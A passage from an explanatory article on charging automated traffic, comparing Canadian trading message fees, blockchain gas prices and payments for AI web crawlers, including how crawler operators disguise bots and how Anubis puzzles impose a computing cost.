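The number of crawlers that pay is harder to determine. The x402 protocol's totals don't show it, because they include payments for many kinds of online service. Cloudflare has proposed a version of the protocol that would let crawlers pay later. Meanwhile, large-scale crawling has continued. Bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in early June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*.

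Cloudflare also tightened its default settings on 15 September 2026. They now block training crawlers on pages with adverts but still admit search crawlers, which bring visitors. Some companies use one crawler for both jobs. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* explains that the strictest applicable setting then governs access, so a publisher that blocks training also blocks Google's main crawler. Like the market makers in Canada, these crawlers do harm and provide a benefit through the same action, and a charge for each request would not distinguish between the two.

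### Identity and escape

None of the three charges tracked the whole harm. The message fee and the gas price reflect the work done by a regulator's or a network's computers, but not the effect of a message or transaction on other traders. A charge per crawl doesn't accurately reflect even the work, because one page can take a site much more work to serve than another.

The charges also differ in how easily a program can avoid them. In Canada, every message carried an identifier that could be traced to a licensed broker, so IIROC knew whom to bill. IIROC also monitored every Canadian stock market, so a program couldn't avoid the charge by switching exchanges within the country. A program could trade abroad, but Malinova and colleagues didn't measure whether any did.

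Blockchain bots can hide more easily, but their operators still have to pay for gas on every transaction. Flashbots found that operators on Base kept switching the programs they used, which can defeat a blacklist. By tracing the profits, it concluded that two operators were behind more than 80% of the spam. Operators can still move to a cheaper network. Spam took a larger share of gas on Arbitrum than on Base on most days between September 2025 and April 2026, after years in which its share had usually been smaller there. But this began before Base introduced its minimum price, so that price can't have been the original cause.

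Crawlers are the hardest to charge, because websites normally answer requests for free and their operators know only what visitors choose to reveal. Drew DeVault, the founder of the software platform SourceHut, complained in 2025 of crawlers that imitated ordinary browsers and spread their requests over tens of thousands of internet addresses. That August, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler to get around blocks, which Perplexity disputed. If disguised crawlers can avoid a charge, it falls only on those that identify themselves, which gives their owners a reason to disguise them too. Deferred payment has the same weakness, since a site's operator has to know whom to bill.

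Some open-source projects charge visitors in computing work, without having to identify them. Anubis, a program released in 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it shows the page. One puzzle delays a reader for a moment, while a crawler that poses as thousands of visitors has to solve thousands of puzzles. But the site receives no money, the computing power is wasted, and readers with slow phones wait the longest.
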